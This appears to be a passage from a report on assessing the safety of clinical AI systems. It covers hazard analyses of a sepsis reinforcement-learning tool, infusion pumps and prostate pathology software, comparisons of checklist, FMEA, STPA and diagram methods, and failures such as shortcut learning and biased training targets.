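The AI Clinician, first published in 2018, is a separate reinforcement-learning system for the same two treatments. Festor, Jia and colleagues examined its safety in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022). Expert clinicians defined the hazards and refined them over several rounds, drawing on published research. The paper does not describe a workshop.

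The researchers chose hazards in which a patient probably received far too little or far too much of one of the treatments. Each hazard has a numerical definition, so a computer can count it in the records. The records came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients, and contained 984,269 decision points. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, the pressure in a large vein near the heart, which gives a rough idea of whether a patient needs fluid.

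| Hazard | Decision points with a patient at risk | Clinicians made the hazardous choice |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure, but no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| High blood pressure, but the maximum dose of vasopressor | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Low blood pressure and low central venous pressure, but no fluid | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
| Normal blood pressure, high central venous pressure and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid, but the maximum dose of fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

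According to the paper, clinicians made 21,489 hazardous choices in total, and the AI Clinician would have made 20,079. The clinicians' total is 1,000 less than the sum of the rows in the table, perhaps because some choices count under two hazards. The AI Clinician did better than clinicians on three of the hazards. The difference was not statistically significant for the third hazard in the table, which had by far the fewest cases.

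Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a modified reward, a technique called reward reshaping. The original reward depended only on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. The researchers added a penalty of 30 points, a figure they found by trial and error, for any decision that matched one of the four hazards. The retrained version made 18,929 hazardous choices, 12% fewer than clinicians and about 6% fewer than the original version. Hazardous choices made up 2.2% of all decision points for clinicians, 2.0% for the original version and 1.9% for the retrained one.

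Retraining reduced the estimated value of the policy from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the clinicians' policy. Festor and colleagues take this as a sign that a system can become safer without losing much performance. Some of the fall was inevitable because the new scoring added penalties. But these values don't show that patients would have done better, because they were estimated from past records using the system's own rewards, and no patient received the recommended doses.

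The comparison may also be unfair to the clinicians. They left low blood pressure untreated more than half the time, which suggests that the definition includes some sensible care. They did so more often in patients with less organ failure, so they may have accepted a low reading when the patient was otherwise fairly well. The researchers tried to exclude patients whose doctors had limited or withdrawn treatment, but acknowledge that some remained. Doctors may also raise blood pressure deliberately after some kinds of bleeding around the brain.

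The reported totals also come from the training data, and the penalty targeted the same four hazards that the researchers then counted. Some improvement was therefore likely, and it might not carry over to new patients. The count of large dose jumps is stronger evidence in this respect because it used patients the model had not seen.

The four hazards do not include sudden dose changes, although two of the researchers had also worked on the vasopressor study. A system could avoid all four and still swing between high and low doses. Festor and colleagues mention other hazards that a finished system would have to cover, such as giving extra fluid to a patient with heart failure. They describe the first version of the AI Clinician as a proof of concept not meant for use on patients.

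### Infusion pumps in intensive care

Both sepsis studies started from a model and examined how its output could cause harm. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, argue that safety work often takes a narrow view of the technology and focuses on measures such as overall performance. Sujan and Habli had earlier worked on a project that started from the ward instead. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* summarises that project, which studied highly automated infusion pumps that would take some decisions independently of staff.

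The researchers wrote four scenarios with different levels of automation to explore what people thought about risk, handing control from clinician to machine, and investigating accidents. They also analysed the safety of such pumps using FRAM, NHS Digital's SMART approach, and SHERPA (the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach).

The FRAM analysis took place in roughly monthly meetings and workshops from September 2018 to May 2019. *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration* (Furniss, Nelson and colleagues, 2020) describes a team that included intensive-care, pharmacy and anaesthesia staff from a 20-bed unit in the English Midlands. Two people with experience of FRAM led the analysis. The non-clinical members saw demonstrations of the pumps and IT systems, and the team walked through the process twice. The participants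 were also the paper's authors, so they were partly studying their own work.

Their diagram contains 38 activities. It shows many places where staff cannot satisfy every rule at once:

- **Orders:** Nurses should have a written prescription before they give a drug. In an emergency, they may act on a spoken order. They may also continue an infusion that is about to run out if no doctor is free to renew it.
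- **Access to the patient:** One patient may need 10 to 20 infusions but have only a few lines to take them. Nurses decide which drugs to give first, and may run one faster than usual to free a line. They may also use an insertion site in poor condition if an urgent drug can't wait.
- **Double checks:** A second nurse should check an infusion before it starts, but may have to leave her own patient to do so. Staff sometimes check together instead of independently, check after the infusion has started, or skip the check.

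The diagram describes existing practice, which does not include an AI-controlled pump, but it suggests how one could go wrong. A pump that could not start without a written prescription could delay an emergency drug. If the pump instead used prescriptions as its record of what the patient had received, it might miss a drug given on a spoken order.

Furniss and colleagues deliberately left out ordinary errors, such as omitting an action or doing the right thing to the wrong object, because they thought looking for failures might distract them from how staff deal with conflicting demands. SHERPA is designed to find such errors. For the double check, a SHERPA analyst might write "check omitted" and suggest a reminder. FRAM shows that the second nurse may not be able to leave her patient, so a reminder might achieve little. A bow-tie would show the check as a barrier, and a group that learned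 that nurses often check together would question whether it was independent. But a group using SHERPA would be more likely to list the error of entering the right rate on the wrong pump.

This example illustrates how the methods differ, but it is not a result from the project. The University of York page gives six joint recommendations, including analysing hazards across the whole clinical pathway, helping clinicians keep their core skills, and designing for handovers between people and machines. It doesn't attribute any of the six to a particular method, so it can't show which method found more.

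These recommendations are sensible but too general to test. A developer would have to make them more specific, and the FRAM diagram could help. For example, the unit has two nurses hear a spoken order for a high-risk drug. A pump could accept such an order after both nurses confirm it, then display "prescription missing" until a doctor writes the prescription.

### Prostate biopsies at an NHS hospital

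The Paige Prostate Suite examines digital images of prostate biopsies. One part classifies each slide as benign or suspicious for cancer, and another grades the cancer on the Gleason scale, which in practice runs from 6 to 10. The pathologist can click a button to see the results but makes the diagnosis herself. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved the detection software, and both parts had the marks required for sale in the UK and the EU.

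Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025), in *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, analysed what could go wrong at one of three NHS trusts introducing the software in a study. The team had clinical, machine-learning and safety expertise, and the pathology department's IT manager helped trace technical failures. The paper describes joint analysis by this team, but no stakeholder workshop or interviews. Two of its seven authors worked for Paige at the time.

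The team used the same five guide words as the vasopressor study and found eight hazards. It rated each for probability and severity:

| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software calls a cancerous slide benign | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| It calls a benign slide suspicious | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| It rightly flags a slide, but its marker points to benign tissue | Low | Negligible | Minor |
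| Its map of suspicious tissue misses part of the tumour | Low | Minor | Minor |
| The map includes benign tissue as well as the tumour | Medium | Minor | Moderate |
| The map shows only benign tissue | Low | Minor | Minor |
| The Gleason score differs from the pathologist's | Medium | Moderate | Moderate |
| The result arrives late | Low | Negligible | Minor |

One new cause of error came from the hospital's IT arrangements. The hospital did not want Paige to see patients' identities, so its systems removed them before sending the images and matched the results to patients afterwards. A mistake in the matching could attach one patient's result to another patient's record. The hospital's IT specialists therefore created a unique link to the results for each patient. The team thought that the added risk offset the benefit of this control, and left the overall ratings for missed and false cancers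 unchanged. Paige could hardly have analysed this risk during development, because each of the three hospitals connected the software differently.

Jia and colleagues conclude that they found new hazards which developers could not have identified. Their comparison with Paige's own hazard log supports a weaker claim, because the log already contained a general hazard of wrong grading or measurement. The team divided this hazard into four more precise ones, three of which concern the tissue map, which was absent from the version approved in the United States. The division was useful because the different errors can affect a pathologist differently.

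The paper gives three examples from the hospital. In the first, the software flagged a benign slide from a patient who had cancer in another sample. In the second, the marker pointed to benign tissue on a slide with a 0.6 mm tumour, although the map included the tumour along with some benign tissue. In the third, the software gave a Gleason score of 8, but the pathologist reported 7. The examples show that these errors occur, but the team had no operational data from which to calculate how often.

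The rating for the misplaced marker is the hardest to accept, because ratings are supposed to describe the risk before clinicians intervene, and this one depends on the clinician. The team rated the severity as negligible because the map now shows the other suspicious areas and pathologists at the hospital had so far found the cancer anyway. In an earlier study, however, a pathologist correctly identified cancer, saw the marker on benign tissue, and changed the diagnosis to benign. If the team had rated the severity as significant, the overall risk would have been moderate, and under the team's own rules the hospital would have had to add a control or explain why the benefits outweighed the risk.

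The safety argument starts with the claim that the hospital has sufficient controls for the risks of introducing Paige. Four narrower claims cover missed cancers, false alarms, partly incorrect results and delays. These divide into five claims that need direct evidence, such as test results or training records. The team marked all five with a diamond, the symbol for an unfinished part of the argument, and expected the evidence to come from the wider evaluation and the hospital's clinical safety staff. The team therefore published an outline of a safety case, which lists the evidence for the hospital to collect but contains little of it.

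The outline also shows how much the hospital relies on its pathologists. For most of the partly incorrect results, the only controls are the manufacturer's testing, user training, and the instruction that a pathologist makes the final decision. Training can at least warn about specific errors. For example, the software may mark too much tissue when biopsy samples lie very close together on a slide, and so miscalculate the tumour's length. A pathologist who knows this can measure the tumour herself on such slides.

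### From a line in the diagram to a signal on the ward

The vasopressor study is the clearest example of a team following one line of a diagram all the way to a test result. A hospital would also need to record the outcome and keep checking it after the software reaches the ward. For the late lactate result in the hypothetical sepsis tool, the full route might look like this, with invented figures:

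| Stage | What the group writes |
|---|---|
| Line in the diagram | A late lactate result leads to a low score and no alert |
| Requirement | If a lactate result is more than 90 minutes late, the handset shows "lactate missing" beside the score |
| Test | Remove the lactate result from 200 past records; the tool passes if the warning appears for all 200 |
| Hazard-log entry | The hazard, its cause, the warning, the test result, a named owner, and a remaining risk of one missed alert a month |
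| Signal to monitor | The share of lactate results that are late each week, and the number of sepsis patients treated late without an alert each month |
| Limit for action | More than 5% of results late in a week, or more than one late treatment a month linked to a missing result |

The requirement has to be something the tool can clearly fail, so "staff should be aware of missing data" would not work. The test in the table shows that the warning appears, but not that a nurse responds to it. The group could check the nurse's response separately in a simulated night shift. Without that check, the estimate of one missed alert a month would still be a guess.

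Missed patients produce no alerts, so someone has to find them by checking whether patients treated for sepsis had an earlier alert. If treatment is still often late even though few results are late, the diagram is probably missing an important cause.

Jia and colleagues recommend collecting data on each of Paige's hazards and its consequences. The hospital would record the software's output, the pathologist's final decision and the reason for any disagreement between them. It would also watch for changes in the incoming images that could make the software less accurate.

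Disagreements could fall because the software has improved or because the pathologists have stopped checking it carefully. To investigate, the hospital could have pathologists read a random sample of slides without seeing the software's results, then compare their readings with those results. This would take pathologists' time, so before the software goes live, the hospital should decide who will do it and how often.

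### When to reopen the analysis

A threat model describes one version of the software, used by certain staff for certain patients in one place. If any of these changes, the group should check whether the arrows and estimates are still correct.

Paige's algorithm stays the same until the company releases a new version. Regulators then have to review the change, and pathologists need to learn about any new ways the software can fail. The hospital should repeat the tests for every hazard, because fixing one problem can change how a model behaves elsewhere. For example, the AI Clinician recommended more low doses of vasopressors after retraining. This may have been a reasonable response to the penalty for untreated low blood pressure, but counting the four hazards could not show whether the extra doses were harmful in other ways.

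The vasopressor model was trained on data from adults who met a specific definition of sepsis. If a hospital wanted to use it for children, the workshop group would have to reconsider the training data, the dose limits and the test results. The group would also need somebody who treats children.

A model's inputs can change even when its software does not. Jia and colleagues cite research on another prostate-cancer model, in which differences in tissue staining between laboratories affected performance more than differences between scanners did. A laboratory that changes its staining method should reopen the analysis. The hospital may also one day let Paige receive patients' identities, which would remove one cause of mismatched results but create a privacy risk that the group would have to consider.

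The pathologist who changed a correct diagnosis did so in a study of past cases. If this happened in practice, the hospital should review its rating of the misplaced marker, even if a colleague caught the error in time. Jia and colleagues say they would revise the rating if the marker led pathologists to stop searching the rest of the slide carefully. Such a habit could develop gradually without causing an obvious incident, so the hospital also needs to review the analysis at fixed intervals.

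## Do workshop diagrams find more than checklists and tables?

No published trial seems to have compared a workshop diagram with a checklist on the same clinical AI system, so nobody can say which would find more hazards. The nearest evidence comes from a clinic for patients on blood thinners, student experiments in computer security, and studies of cars, trains and a ship. In several of these, two methods applied to the same system found different problems, and neither method found all of them.

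### Checklists, FMEA tables and what-if sessions

People often call three different methods "checklists", and the British Ministry of Defence's name for the what-if method includes the word. The table applies each method to the hypothetical sepsis tool.

| Method | What the group starts with | Example | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Questions that somebody else wrote beforehand | "Did the training data include every group of patients on whom staff will use the tool?" | An answer to each question |
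| Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) | A list of the steps in the work | "The laboratory files the lactate result: how could this step fail?" | A table with a scored row for each failure |
| Structured what-if session (SWIFT) | The same steps, with guide words | "What if the lactate result is late?" | A list of risks, usually ranked |

Only the checklist gives participants the hazards, or at least strong hints of them, before the workshop starts. With the other two, participants have to supply the hazards themselves, as they do with a diagram. For example, a group that doesn't know about the night nurse's paper notes will leave them out of an FMEA table as well as a diagram.

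FMEA's weakness is that it considers one failing step at a time. The VA's weight update rule, which changed the dosing weight of chemotherapy patients, would be easy to miss because every step worked. A what-if session is quicker and less structured, so someone could ask about the rule, but nothing in the method would prompt them to.

The methods also overlap. FMEA and what-if groups often work from a diagram of the process, and STPA's four prompts are a very short checklist. Few of the studies below therefore compare a pure diagram with a pure list.

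### What health AI checklists are for

The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), which a European Commission expert group published in 2020, is a set of questions for an organisation to ask about its own system. The questions follow the group's seven ethical principles and apply to AI in any sector, so they can cover whether a human oversees the system but not details specific to a hospital, such as whether the night nurse has time to oversee it.

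Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL) is closer to the sepsis alert. Kim, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)*, describe how a group of US health-care organisations and their partners built it to stop AI tools from widening health gaps between groups of patients. It has 37 procedures for an existing tool and 34 for a new one, arranged around eight decisions a hospital makes as it adopts AI. Each procedure lists the people and data it needs.

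HEAAL came partly from a workshop. Its makers first interviewed 89 people, including 13 experts in AI ethics and bias, and found no agreement on how to assess a tool's effect on equity. They then brought together 77 people from ten health-care organisations and four partner organisations to discuss real cases. Six developers with different backgrounds, including a clinician, a lawyer and a community representative, turned the ideas into procedures. The work took seven months, and few hospitals could spend that long on one tool.

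Data scientists at Duke University's health system tried the first version on a model that predicts sepsis in children. They kept repeating similar analyses because the procedures were grouped by principle, so the developers rearranged the procedures to follow the order of the work. The testers also wanted instructions to "seek approval from" a named person rather than "engage" them. A team that has only emailed a nurse can claim to have engaged her, but not to have her approval.

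In the second test, the project manager found that HEAAL took substantial effort but was manageable and helped reveal possible gaps in algorithms. The testers came from the team that had written the sepsis case study, so a hospital starting from nothing might find it harder. Two other teams planned to apply it to their own models.

HEAAL should prompt a hospital to check whether the sepsis tool works equally well for different ethnic groups, which participants in a ward-based workshop might forget to do. Because HEAAL focuses on equity, it is unlikely to prompt a check for flat handset batteries. Norway's Helsedirektoratet offers a broader set of considerations for buying and using health AI, organised into six phases. Later phases revisit topics such as risk and quality in more depth, and organisations can consider low-risk systems in less detail.

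Reporting guidelines look like hazard checklists but are meant for writing up studies. DECIDE-AI, for example, lists what researchers should include when they publish an early clinical evaluation of AI decision support. Following it can lead them to disclose errors they saw, but a hospital could complete every item and still have missed an important hazard.

### What-if questions against FMEA in an anticoagulation clinic

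*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) offers the most useful comparison from health care. It compared a what-if session with a health-care version of FMEA at a London service for patients taking warfarin. Warfarin prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding, so pharmacists test patients' blood regularly and adjust the dose with help from decision-support software. The comparison did not include a threat diagram built in a workshop.

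A separate group of three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer used each method. None of the participants had used such methods before. The same two facilitators ran both sessions on one day, using the same diagram of the clinic's tasks.

In the FMEA session, the group rated each failure from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for severity. A colour-coded grid combined the two ratings, so a likely failure with a catastrophic effect was red. The group then decided which of the amber and red failures needed further analysis.

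| | What-if session | FMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 2 hours | 6 hours, including lunch |
| Risks found | 61 | 72 |
| Also found by the other group | 17 | 16 |
| Partly found by the other group | 11 | 14 |
| Missed by the other group | 33 | 42 |

The FMEA group found only 11 more risks than the what-if group in about three times as long, although it also rated every risk it found. More than half of the risks on each group's list had no match on the other's. The what-if group fully matched none of the 12 red risks that the FMEA group wanted to pursue. It partly matched five, including the risk that staff might not understand the limitations of the decision-support algorithm, and had nothing similar to the other seven, which included writing down the wrong dose.

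Potts and colleagues used the overlap between the groups to estimate how many risks existed in total, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from how many they catch twice. If partial matches count as half, the FMEA group found 37% of the what-if group's risks. If it also found 37% of all risks, its 72 risks put the total at about 72 / 0.37 = 195. The same calculation for the what-if group, which found 61 risks and 32% of the FMEA group's, gives 61 / 0.32 = 191, and the researchers' more careful formula gives 190. By that last estimate, the two groups together found about 110 of the 190 risks.

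The estimate assumes that the two groups worked independently and that every risk was equally easy to find. But the groups shared a diagram and facilitators, and both would tend to notice the obvious risks. This makes the overlap between their lists larger and the estimated total too low. Matching the risks also required judgement, and the two researchers who compared the lists agreed only moderately at first.

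Both groups missed several problems that the service already knew about. Earlier investigations and interviews had identified poor communication with other services, especially GPs, as a serious danger, but the task diagram and most of the discussion covered only what happened inside the clinic. Neither group mentioned needle safety or mismatches between a patient's paper and electronic records. The FMEA group raised patients' understanding of their treatment but set the general topic aside because it didn't fit the process. It kept one narrower entry on its list, about explaining a new dose.

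A generic clinic checklist would probably have included needles, and might have included communication with GPs. Nobody gave either group a checklist, so this is an inference, but it shows how a list could help even people who know their workplace well.

Potts and colleagues conclude that the what-if session seemed less effective than FMEA. The numbers are weak evidence for this, because the groups had different people and very different amounts of time. The researchers also cite participants' feedback, but they report it inconsistently. They write that only FMEA participants thought they had discovered new hazards, but in their table of answers, all five what-if participants thought so too. However, four of the five FMEA participants said the workshop had changed their understanding of risk, compared with one in the what-if group.

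Counting risks can also be misleading, because a few may account for most of the danger. *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk-assessment methods for patient safety*, a review of methods used around surgery, mentions a what-if study that found 102 risks. That study's top 20 recommendations covered about 75% of the total estimated risk.

### Finding threats with diagrams and with text

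Security researchers have come closer to isolating the effect of diagrams. *Security Risk Assessment Methods* (Labunets, 2016) reports a series of experiments comparing CORAS, which uses diagrams, with methods that use text and tables. Outside experts judged the quality of what participants found.

In the first experiment, 25 professionals and 15 students worked in 15 mixed groups on electronic health records or a smart electricity grid. It tested five methods with about three groups for each, too few to draw conclusions about effectiveness. The next two experiments used only the electricity grid. Each compared two methods, and every participant or group tried both.

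| Participants | CORAS compared with | Threats found |
|---|---|---|
| 28 students, in groups | SREP, a text-based method | About 50% more with CORAS, a statistically significant difference |
| 29 students, working alone | SecRAM, a text-based method | About 40% more good-quality threats with SecRAM, not statistically significant |

*An Experimental Comparison of Two Risk-Based Security Methods* (Paci, 2013) covers the experiment with 28 students, and *An experiment on comparing textual vs. visual industrial methods* (Labunets, Paci and Massacci, 2014) covers the one with 29. The thesis describes the same experiments, so the papers aren't separate evidence.

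If drawing were a strong advantage in itself, CORAS should have done better both times. The second result could easily be chance, but it does not support the first. SREP and SecRAM also differ from CORAS in their steps and supporting materials, so even the 50% advantage may have little to do with diagrams. Labunets identifies catalogues of common threats, which do much the same job as checklists, as one feature that can affect how well a method works.

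Threat modelling also involves identifying security measures. In the experiment with 28 students, the text method produced about 20% more good-quality measures, though the thesis reports this difference as significant in one place and not significant in another. In the experiment with 29 students, there was no difference in the number of measures.

In the later experiment, participants rated CORAS significantly higher for ease of use, usefulness and willingness to use it again. These ratings did not correlate with the number or quality of the threats they found. Hospitals should therefore be wary of judging a workshop by its feedback forms, because participants can enjoy drawing a diagram and still miss the main danger.

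These experiments don't test the best argument for a diagram in a clinical workshop, which is that a nurse can see what a developer has drawn and object to it. The participants in the two larger comparisons were all computer science students, and in one comparison the students worked alone. They were also looking for security threats, while most hazards of a sepsis alert are accidents.

Another set of experiments suggests that the content of a group's diagram may matter more than whether the group draws one. *Model Comprehension for Security Risk Assessment*, by Labunets, Massacci and colleagues, describes how Stålhane and Sindre compared written descriptions of how people use a system with diagrams of the same thing. People using text found more threats related to users' behaviour, while those using sequence diagrams, which show messages passing between parts of a system, found more threats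 in the system's internal workings. In an earlier comparison, text also helped people find more cases of treating the wrong patient.

For the sepsis tool, a data-flow diagram might lead a group to the late lactate result but distract it from the nurse who silences her handset. A second picture, or a written account of a night shift, would help the group notice her.

### Reading somebody else's diagram

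Many people who need the results won't attend the workshop. Labunets, Massacci and colleagues tested whether such readers understand diagrams or tables better. They gave people a finished risk model as either a CORAS diagram or a table, and asked questions such as which assets a given incident could harm. Some models covered a health-care network and others covered online banking.

The researchers measured precision, the share of a reader's answers that were correct, and recall, the share of the correct answers that the reader found.

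| | Table | Diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, first study (69 people) | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Recall, first study | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Precision, second study (83 people) | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Recall, second study | 0.88 | 0.68 |

On a question with ten correct answers, readers of a table would typically find about nine and readers of a diagram about seven. The answers that diagram readers miss could include the hazard a ward manager most needs to know about.

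Table readers also did better on questions that require following several connections, where diagrams might be expected to help. On the more complex questions in the second study, 80% of table readers reached the overall median for recall, compared with 23% of diagram readers.

Most participants were students who knew little about security or the systems in the scenarios. *Model comprehension for security risk assessment*, a short later paper with the same title, reports an online test of 61 professionals with an average of nine years' experience. They also understood tables best, and they understood diagrams better with text labels than with icons.

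None of this shows that a table would have helped people find the threats. People who have spent a morning drawing a diagram also know what its arrows mean, unlike these readers. A sensible response is to draw the diagram during the workshop and then copy every route into a table for everyone else. In England the hazard log could serve as that table. Each row should keep the whole route, since a ward manager who reads only "late lactate result" won't learn that a low score may also reassure the nurse.

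### STPA against FMEA

Studies comparing STPA with FMEA disagree about how much difference the method makes. Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and his co-authors applied FMEA to a car collision-avoidance system and got results similar to those of an earlier STPA of the same system. One case can't show that this is usual, and analysts who already know a system from an earlier analysis may find the same hazards whichever method they use.

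In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, 21 students analysed train doors, traffic collision avoidance and anti-lock brakes. STPA led to a wider range of safety requirements than FMEA or fault trees did, but took beginners longer. The students found the methods about equally easy to use and understand.

A longer list of requirements is useful only if the extra ones prevent harm, and the experiment concerned software requirements for machines, not ward work. Still, a method in which analysts ask when a working command becomes dangerous can be expected to produce a wider range of requirements. A review closer to medicine, *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, describes STPA and FMEA as focusing on distinct aspects of risk, so they can identify different causes and remedies.

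For the sepsis tool, FMEA would deal well with the laboratory's late result and the flat battery. STPA would be more likely to reveal the IT team's one-sided feedback on alerts. A hospital with limited time might use FMEA for the equipment and the data feed, and keep STPA for the few decisions that several people or systems share.

### A list and two diagrams on a ship

*A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (Sahay, Sepulveda Estay and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to comparing a list with diagrams on one system. It analyses a model of a ship whose computers control its route, engine and the water in its ballast tanks. STRIDE is the list, because it applies the same six threats to every component. STPA-Sec is a version of STPA for security.

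The researchers did the analyses themselves, without a workshop, so the comparison mostly reflects their own judgement. They consider STRIDE very good at listing cyber threats, but it ignores accidents and still needs an experienced user to work out, for example, how an attacker could impersonate the engine controller. They like that CORAS shows how a threat spreads through the ship, but warn that it has no structured way of finding threats and depends on experts.

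An STPA-Sec analysis found 17 unsafe control actions for a single command, the one that starts the ballast pump. However, its table lists the same three causes twice, once where the command is dangerous and once where it is missing. These causes are a person, a broken component or a hacker compromising the engine controller. Several other entries, such as a congested communication channel, are also causes rather than unsafe actions. A count like this depends heavily on how the analyst fills in the table.

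Sahay and colleagues then suggest using STRIDE's list as an input to CORAS and STPA-Sec. In their example, they add tampering, impersonation, denial of service and repudiation to a CORAS diagram, where all four lead to the wrong water level in the tank. They say this helps identify more threats in a structured way, but they don't test it with a separate group or count the threats it adds.

The example also shows how a list can make a diagram worse. According to the paper's own STRIDE analysis, repudiation (denying an action) could hamper the investigation of an incident, but it is hard to see how it would change the water level. It seems to be in the diagram because it was on the list. Workshop participants could make the same mistake with a checklist item, and a facilitator can guard against this by asking them to trace each step from the item to its effect on a patient.

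### Open discussion first, then the checklist

The main argument for a checklist is that it draws on problems others have already met. A hospital that has never used a sepsis model can still ask about drift, missing data and patients not represented in the training set. Two hospitals can compare their answers to the same questions, and new staff can repeat the exercise the next year. A checklist also makes the workshop depend less on who attends. If no data scientist can come, the group still asks about training data, though it may have to send the question to the manufacturer.

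Checklists are usually quick, but the more demanding ones are not. HEAAL's 37 procedures include data analysis and approvals, and probably take far more than the ten hours of participants' time spent on the what-if session in London. Diagrams can also take a long time, as in the radiotherapy analyses. The time needed depends mostly on how thoroughly people investigate each answer.

A general checklist is written by someone who has never seen the ward, so it would not include a question about whether twenty patients share one computer trolley. A true answer to a checklist question can also hide a problem. The sepsis team could answer yes to "Does a human review the output?" because a nurse sees every score. A diagram with an arrow from the score to the nurse's own check would at least prompt the team to ask whether the score might falsely reassure her.

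The diagram, however, contains only what the people in the room know and are willing to say. The London clinic's groups knew their work well and still missed the needles. The methods therefore fail in different ways, which is a good reason to use both. Potts and colleagues recommend combining several methods, including investigations of past incidents.

There is a good case for opening the checklist only after the group finishes its first diagram. People who see a list first tend to treat it as complete, as some participants did in the trials of risk cards for health software. They may also run out of time before they reach anything specific to their own ward. If they use the list afterwards, it can fill gaps without determining what they discuss.

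No experiment seems to have tested this order for clinical AI, and the ship researchers suggest the reverse, using the list as an input to the diagram. They may be right for some groups, such as beginners who have never thought about distribution shift. These participants might not know where to start, and a few examples could help. An experienced nurse needs examples less, and more is lost if they draw her attention away from what she knows.

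A hospital can try the order at little cost. With the sepsis tool, the group might spend 90 minutes on the diagram and then 30 minutes on the checklist. For each item, the secretary writes one of three answers:

- The hazard is already on the diagram, with a reference to the arrow.
- The hazard is new, and the group draws its route to patient harm.
- The item doesn't apply, for a stated reason.

A hospital can judge whether the checklist is worth an extra half hour by counting the hazards it adds. If it adds eight, and a clinician who was not at the workshop considers three of them serious, the time was well spent. If it adds none after several workshops, the hospital could shorten it or look for a better one.

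These counts would show what the checklist adds to an open discussion, but not whether it matters which comes first. To test that, researchers would need to randomly assign groups to start with the list or with an empty page, give both the same total time, and ask clinicians who don't know which order each group used to judge the hazards. The groups would need similar mixes of staff, since one talkative participant could affect the results more than the order does. About a dozen hospitals using the same sepsis model could run a first trial.

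## Can a workshop foresee failures that come from training data?

A workshop can foresee some failures that come from training data, but it can rarely confirm them. Clinicians can often name the patients or care practices that might mislead a model. Someone then has to test the model on suitable cases to find out whether it fails. Some failures appear only when someone reviews the model's past mistakes.

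The learned component makes failures hard to foresee. An engineer can list the parts of a handset and ask how each could break, but the sepsis tool's score may depend on a pattern in past records that nobody chose or knows about.

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a skin-cancer model that detects the marks surgeons draw on the skin instead of features of the mole. It also warns that a model's errors can differ greatly from human ones. In medical imaging, 60–70% of human errors are failures of perception, such as missing a second abnormality after finding the first. A model always processes the whole image, so a radiologist's list of the mistakes colleagues make may not match the mistakes the model makes.

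The table applies the main kinds of learned failure to the sepsis tool. The example of fabricated text involves a hypothetical later version that also summarises the patient's notes.

| Kind of failure | What clinicians could suggest | What needs the model or its data | A test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Doctors order a lactate test when they already suspect sepsis | Whether the order itself raises the score | Remove the order from past records and compare the scores |
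| Distribution shift | The hospital has just opened a kidney unit | How far its patients differ from those in the training data | Run the tool on recent local records without showing staff the scores |
| Poor training target | Billing codes miss some patients who had sepsis | Which records counted as sepsis in training | Ask clinicians to review a sample of the labels |
| Poor performance in a subgroup | Beta-blockers hold down the heart rate | The share of these patients whom the tool misses | Measure the miss rate in each group |
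| Misleading confidence | Nurses take a score of 31 to mean "safe" | How many patients with that score develop sepsis | Compare scores with outcomes |
| Fabricated text | An invented allergy would change treatment | How often the summaries contain inventions | Check every statement in a sample against the notes |
| Feedback into later data | Early antibiotics stop some patients from becoming septic | Whether the next training set counts them as false alarms | Review the labels of patients treated after an alert |

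### Shortcuts and the asthma rule

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which then shows up on X-rays. Liu and colleagues describe a model for finding collapsed lungs that had learned to detect the drain. Its AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. It therefore worked less well on patients who still needed a diagnosis than on those whose doctors had already made one.

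A chest doctor could predict this problem if asked which features appear on an X-ray only because staff already know the diagnosis. Testing for it takes more work, because hospital data often don't record whether an image shows a drain, so someone has to look at the images and label them.

A better-known case dates from the 1990s, when researchers in the United States trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that asthma lowered the risk of death. This was true in the records, because patients with both asthma and pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that sent these patients home on the model's advice would have denied them that treatment. The researchers decided not to use a more accurate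 neural network trained on the same data, because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) recounts the case.

A workshop could have caught the asthma problem, but probably only if somebody had asked, "Which patients do well because we already treat them as being in danger?" Any doctor in the room would have known that asthma patients get more intensive care, but few would have connected this with a model's training data unprompted. The group could then have compared the model's predictions for two patients who were identical except that one had asthma. In practice, the researchers found the problem by reading a rule that a model had learned.

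### A target that stands in badly for need

In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that American health-care organisations used to select patients for extra help. Its training target, the outcome it learned to predict, was the cost of a patient's care, which was used as a substitute for how much care the patient needed. Black patients' care tended to cost less than that of equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care, so the algorithm gave them lower scores.

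*Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*, an article on AI in health economics, attributes the bias to the choice of target, not the type of model. It cites the figures 17.7% and 46.5%, which in the original study are Black patients' share of the people selected before and after correcting for the bias.

Of the historical failures, a workshop would have had the best chance of foreseeing this one, because somebody chose the target and could have told the group about it. Given one line of documentation, "predicts next year's costs", a patient or social worker could have objected that people who struggle to see a doctor cost little however ill they are. To learn the size of the problem, the group would still have needed data comparing how ill Black and white patients with the same score were.

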